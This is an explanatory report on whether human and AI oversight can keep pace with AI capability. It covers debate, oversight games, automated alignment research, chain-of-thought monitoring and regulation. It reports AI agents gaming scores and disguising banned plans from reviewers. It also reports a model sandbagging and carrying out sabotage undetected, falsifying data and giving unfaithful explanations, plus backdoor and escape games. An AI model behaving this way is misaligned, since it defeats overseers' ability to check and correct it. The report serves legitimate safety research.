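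The method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but Bob gives each one a probability of 99%. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, which is too little for Alice to exploit, yet the conclusion looks doubtful. The method therefore accepts only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. An argument that software works might qualify if it rests on many overlapping tests, since no single test has to be decisive. Nobody knows how many important arguments can take this form. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three mathematicians who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

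Guan and Hou trained models to debate in this way and found that the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. They argue that the theory's incentives don't hold under ordinary training methods. However, their debaters had only a billion parameters, and untrained versions sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the failure may be mostly due to weak models. Much stronger models checked the final claims, so the experiment didn't test whether a weak overseer could supervise a strong system.

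Judging long arguments also takes human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a measure of how much of a debate a judge has to inspect, and finds that, in theory, very little is enough even for complex problems. This saves the judge work but doesn't help an honest debater who can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

### Judges with biases

Debate also fails if the judge responds to style instead of substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI-written debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing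 the culprit or an innocent suspect.

The title overstates the finding. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation might achieve less. Only one side used the techniques, and the effects might partly cancel out if both did. The judges also hadn't read the story, so the gap between them and the debaters was artificial. But a system trained to win debates would search for whatever works on its judge, and might find something stronger than these four techniques.

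Like word limits, using several judges is a partial remedy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, combining people's verdicts in a weighted vote after a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. Discussion could even do harm. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority switched sides more often when they were right than when they were wrong. More diverse panels reversed this pattern. Many copies of one AI judge therefore seem a poor substitute for judges who make different mistakes.

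### Tasks with no clear answer

Nearly all the evidence comes from questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to tell whether a method worked. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use an automatic checker instead of a debate. Oversight methods would be most useful for work such as interpreting an experiment or choosing a research plan, where a persuasive but wrong argument may be much harder to recognise.

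In one approach, called *sandwiching*, non-experts answer questions with help from a capable but not fully trustworthy model, and researchers compare their answers with those of specialists. The tests can cover medicine, law and perhaps research planning, but not questions that no specialist can answer. For those, developers would have to assume that an oversight method that worked on easier questions still worked.

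Debate may still help with part of an unclear task. Two systems debating a research plan might disagree about whether an earlier experiment had a control group, which a person could look up. But if they agreed on the facts and disagreed about which direction was more promising, the debate might never reach a claim that anyone could check.

AI companies don't yet appear to rely on these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production.

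## Whether oversight can keep pace with capability

An oversight method that works on today's models may fail on next year's. Keeping control therefore depends on how fast AI systems get better at evading their overseers and how fast the overseers get better at catching them. Developers and governments can try to slow the first kind of improvement or speed up the second.

### Oversight as a game with ratings

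Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between unequal players. One player tries to get something past the other, who is usually less capable and tries to prevent it. Each player has an Elo rating, as chess players do, and the difference between the ratings gives the odds:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind and 91% when it is 400 points ahead.

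Each of these ratings applies to a single game. To find out how skill at a game depends on general ability, Engels and colleagues compared each model's rating in the game with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed amount of skill. Once the model plays as well as anyone could, more ability makes no difference.

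They first tested this on a counting game in which players take turns raising a total by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11 and 16. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their results roughly followed the three stages. Once a model was clever enough to find the winning strategy, more intelligence didn't help.

Whether oversight can keep pace depends partly on whether the system or its overseer stops improving first. The overseer has time to catch up if the system can't get any better at a task such as hiding faults in a short program, but the system can keep pulling ahead if the overseer reaches its limit first.

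### Comparing the two rates

Suppose a system gains 300 points a year in an oversight game and its overseer gains 200. The table shows how often the overseer would win after a year if they started level, and how long a 400-point lead would last. All the rates are invented.

| System's gain per year | Overseer's gain per year | Overseer wins after one year | Time until a 400-point lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
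| 300 | 200 | 36% | 4 years |
| 600 | 200 | 9% | 1 year |
| 600 | 400 | 24% | 2 years |
| 300 | 400 | 64% | never |

In the second row, AI progress speeds up and oversight does not, so the overseer falls as far behind in one year as it would have in four. In the third row, both go twice as fast, but the overseer still does worse than in the first row because the gap also grows twice as fast. An overseer that is already falling behind has to gain as many points as the system does to keep up, so speeding up oversight in proportion to capability is not enough.

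An overseer can keep pace even if its general ability rises more slowly than the system's. Suppose the system gains 300 points of general ability a year, and each point adds half a point to its skill at evasion. The overseer gains only 200 points, but each adds a full point to its skill at detection. Detection then improves by 200 points a year and evasion by 150, so the overseer gains 50 points on the system each year. Choosing tasks and rules that favour the overseer can therefore help as much as building a better overseer.

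The win rate an overseer needs depends on whether people can recover from a defeat. An overseer that wins 36% of contests has about a 99% chance of catching a system at least once in ten independent attempts. That may be enough if the damage is reversible and developers respond to the first detection. If a single success lets the system escape permanently, even an overseer that wins 91% of contests has only about a 39% chance of stopping all ten attempts.

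### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues measured these relationships in four games. In debate, where the overseer is the judge, more capable judges were more often right, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. The main test used questions that invite common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, neither judges nor debaters did much better as their capability increased.

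The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the system is 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the system tries to do | Who gains more skill from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win the judge over to a wrong answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | Overseer | 13.5% |
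| Backdoor code | Plant a hidden fault in a program | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. At this gap, the debate gives the judge almost no help. In the other games, a random player would almost never win, so their figures are not directly comparable with debate's.

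Oversight does badly in games where overseers gain more from general ability, because an overseer 400 points behind also loses more from its lack of ability. The steeper the relationship between general ability and performance at oversight, the more developers gain from building better overseers and the more they lose if they have to rely on weak ones.

In the code game, more capable models planted successful faults more often, mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among faults that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to detect.

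The 400-point figures are extrapolations. The models that Engels and colleagues listed for an earlier version of the study spanned 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from 1103 to 1377. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the method, which developers could apply to newer models and more realistic tasks.

### Chains of overseers

A large capability gap can be divided into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*, and their success rates for a 400-point gap already assume the best number of steps.

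Adding steps makes each contest easier, but oversight has to succeed at every step. Suppose the game favors overseers enough that they win 91% of the time against a system of equal general ability. Suppose also that the target system is 400 points more capable, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. Their formula then gives these results.

| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
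|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps work best here, but they raise the chance of success only from 50% to 58%. If overseers and systems of equal ability were evenly matched, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Adding steps helps only when the method gives overseers an advantage over systems of equal ability.

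The formula also treats the steps as independent. If the first overseer misses a flaw in the second model, that model may be a worse overseer than its ability suggests, which would make the later steps less likely to succeed. Finding problems in the early steps might instead help with the later ones.

With oversight chains, the risk also depends on the speed of progress. Engels and colleagues consider a world in which developers repeat such a process at regular intervals and any failure is permanent. If each round has a 1% chance of failure, people have an even chance of keeping control through 69 rounds. That many rounds would take about 34 years at one every six months, less than six years at one a month, and about 16 months at one a week. These figures assume that the risk per round stays the same. Faster rounds might each be safer if they brought smaller changes, but they would also leave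 less time for checking.

### What the games leave out

The games are much simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive their overseers, and a system that learned to deceive during training might behave differently. The code only had to pass automated tests, and people could often spot its hidden faults. In the wargame, another model played the narrator and decided whether the AI escaped, so winning required a convincing story rather than an actual break-in. The debate game assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

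The games also assume that the system always tries to win. Most current models don't try to evade oversight most of the time, so a 9% success rate for oversight does not imply a 91% chance of losing control. The risk also depends on how often systems try, which better alignment would reduce, and on what they could do if they succeeded.

### Using AI to speed up safety research

The obvious way to improve oversight faster is to have AI systems work on it. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, AI agents recovered 97% of the weak-to-strong gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this experiment as a test of whether models can help alignment research as much as they help develop their successors. Wen and colleagues point out that a company could in principle run thousands of such agents and fit months of human research into hours.

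The task suited automation because a program could score every attempt, but the agents also exploited the score. Some found the correct answers to questions they were unsure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the total rose. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed the weak supervisor that the experiment was meant to study. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The researchers concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

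In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train a broader set of problems out of small open models. The ten common faults included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. For every fault, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents found better ones than the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150.

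In a small test in the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI 156) wrote training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI 158), that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

That is an impressive result for two and a half days of work, and it suggests that safety training could keep up with a fairly rapid sequence of models. But two ECI points are only about six weeks of progress at the recent pace. The audit also looked for ten faults that people already knew about, and models from the same company ran it.

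Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get. Their agents could try many ideas because each training run took only about half an hour. More serious faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so testing a single fix would take far longer.

Cheating was rare in this study. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and most of those only repeated a run in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, the agents tried and failed to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that do.

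### Checking the safety research

Someone has to check the work of automated safety researchers, and the most important work is the hardest to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that automation could lead a company to release a misaligned system even if none of the AIs doing its research intended harm. Many alignment questions have no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. AIs trained on human data and ratings would make similar errors, which their overseers would tend to miss.

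Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how a company would combine many studies into one overall judgement of safety. If ten studies each had an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, all ten would miss it about once in ten million times, but if they all had the same blind spot, they would miss it one time in five. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors to be correlated, because the AIs doing the research may share weights, training data and methods. A company could then become very confident based on what was really one piece of evidence.

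*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI's alignment team, explains that capability research has an advantage because researchers can test an idea for a more capable model by building it and measuring the result. It would be dangerous to test ideas for keeping a superintelligent system safe by building one. Experts can still judge whether the safety research looks good, but training AI systems to win experts' approval can teach them to produce work that looks good but is wrong.

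The best reply is that much safety research resembles ordinary science. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* calls this empirical alignment research and argues that people have a good record of evaluating such science. AI could also do a great deal of empirical work on improving oversight, which would make it easier to check research that is more conceptual.

The evidence so far fits both sides of this argument. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to keep their ideas legible. The automated experiments were all on problems with a score, where both sides expect automation to work best. None tested whether AI could judge an argument that a much more capable system is safe.

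Anthropic reports that checking code has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of it. The company now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes first. This speeds up oversight, but Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Oversight can also get worse when the overseer stays the same. One of the main ways to monitor a reasoning model is to read the *chain of thought* it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that reading the chain of thought was substantially less informative for Astra than for earlier models. In the tests, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, read Astra's reasoning and tried to work out, for example, whether Astra had cheated on a task. This was therefore a practical case of a weaker model overseeing a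 stronger one.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty and left out evidence that the monitor needed. When Astra did reason at length, the monitor did about as well as before on some tests but worse on others. In one of the tests where the monitor did worse, a change to the task altered Astra's answers, but Astra explained them as if the change had played no part.

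Astra can also do more without written reasoning, and reading its chain of thought can't reveal a plan it didn't write out. OpenAI cites AISI tests which suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have increased about tenfold. That length had previously doubled about once a year, so a tenfold increase would be more than three years' progress at the old rate.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade monitoring. When told to, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. Its control over its own chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI is still investigating. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

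Astra nevertheless appears to be better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's tests that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was aligned.

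OpenAI has a model that seems to need less oversight but is harder to oversee. This may be a net benefit if the improvement in alignment is real and lasts, but developers rely partly on monitoring to find out whether it is real. OpenAI says that if later models become harder to monitor in the same way, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

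OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. The system card doesn't state the limit. The company is also investigating alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words.

Competition could make the problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed at OpenAI's use of looped transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its computation internally before writing each word. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Its chief scientist, Jakub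 Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### Limits on the pace of capability

The alternative to speeding up oversight is to slow capability progress, or to require each advance to wait until oversight is ready for it. Chan and colleagues want governments to begin by gathering information. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, how they supervise the AI systems involved and what incidents occur. Independent evaluators could also test models before companies use them internally. At the most advanced companies, auditors could work on site, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

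They also suggest that governments prepare ways to restrain an acceleration. A company might have to show that it was monitoring its automated research properly before it could continue. Data centres could have procedures for pausing particular AI research jobs, and the riskiest tests could be run on isolated networks. Governments could also limit how much capabilities increase within a given period.

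Such a limit could leave the present pace almost unaffected. Suppose a rule allowed at most 20 ECI points of progress in any 12 months. At the recent rate of about 17 points a year, no company would reach the limit. A company progressing twelve times as fast would reach it in about five weeks, then have to wait most of a year before progressing further.

In the earlier example, such a rule would hold the system's gain at 300 points a year. If AI-run safety research meanwhile doubled the overseer's gain to 400, the overseer would win 64% of contests after a year.

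Making the rule work would be much harder. An index of benchmark scores is imprecise, and companies know more about their internal models than any regulator does. A company might avoid the limit by testing its models less thoroughly, or a model might deliberately do badly on the tests, as Astra did when instructed. A regulator would need several measures, including some that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as how much compute the company used.

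### What companies have promised

Some companies already restrict their own models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also limits the model's use for an initial period and pauses any work that doesn't meet the new rules. These checks apply to internal use, where a software intelligence explosion would take place, but OpenAI sets the standard and can change it.

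AI companies can withdraw their safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Critics cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic now says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company led. A joint pause would need agreement among well-resourced companies in several countries on what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide. This account of what a useful pause requires is more realistic, but it also means that Anthropic's promise has no effect until many others act.

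### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest oversight powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Losing market access matters less to a company that uses a model only for its own research. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal testing.

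In the United States, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Chan and colleagues propose. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer. If AI progress took 17 months to speed up tenfold, a law passed once an explosion was clearly under way could take effect after most of it was over. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare the powers in advance.

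The rules in force cover products much more than what happens inside a company, so a company could fully comply with a rule about releases while its internal models improved at any speed. Chan and colleagues find existing reporting rules inadequate for internal research, including the frontier AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025 and the EU's code of practice. They also cite Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) on this point.

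### Objections to slowing down

Rivals who don't slow down are the most serious practical problem. If only the most careful companies pause, less careful ones may take the lead. Open models are an estimated four months behind the best closed ones, so if the leading companies alone paused for longer than that, they could lose their lead, and the world would have gained little time.

An agreement could prevent this if each side could check that the others were complying. Anthropic notes that countries have verified arms agreements before, but needed decades to build the methods and the trust. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a party that broke the agreement by continuing while others paused could gain an enormous advantage. Monitoring chips and electricity may be more practical than monitoring ideas, but it would do less to reveal runaway progress that came from better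 software.

Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI development. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that holds back every company except one it favours. This could cause the concentration of power they hope to prevent. Published criteria, independent auditors and review by courts would reduce the danger, but each would also slow the system's response.

A badly designed limit might also hold back safety research. Chen and colleagues used frontier models as their agents, and better models would probably do better safety work. But a limit on new capabilities need not stop companies from using the models they already have. A slowdown would do little good if nobody used the extra time to work on safety. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could direct more research towards safety with tax incentives, prizes and access to compute.

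Slower progress delays the benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years or decades. A limit close to today's pace would give up that acceleration, but benefits would arrive no later than they would at the current rate. A pause would delay them further. If it delayed an important treatment by six months, people whom the treatment could have saved would die.

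How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a permanent loss of control is without it, and experts disagree widely about that. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the chance negligible, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at roughly 10–20%. Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the default outcome of superintelligence.
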